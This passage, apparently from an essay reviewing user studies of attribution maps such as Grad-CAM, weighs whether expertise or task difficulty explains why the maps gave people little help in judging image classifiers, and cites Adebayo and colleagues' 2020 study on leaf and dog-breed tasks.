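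The objection that participants were laypeople is weaker. The technology graduates had an error rate of almost 40%, the machine-learning researchers did no better with Grad-CAM than lay users, and the neurosurgeons gained less than one percentage point from maps. But these experts judged an unfamiliar network for a short time. An engineer who works with the same classifier for months and can choose which images to test might learn much more from its maps.

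Some tasks may also have been too easy for a map to matter. If a photograph clearly shows a beagle and the network classifies it as a poodle, people can see the mistake without a map. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge in their 2020 study that people may have relied on the labels for this reason, and might behave differently where they have no expertise. Results for unfamiliar subjects are mixed. Maps helped people predict the network's answers for leaves they couldn't classify themselves, but didn't help them check its answers for dog breeds. The leaf task had only two classes, and people saw examples of the network's answers, so they could learn its rule without knowing any botany. To check the network's answer for a dog, people needed to know the correct breed, which an attribution map doesn't show.
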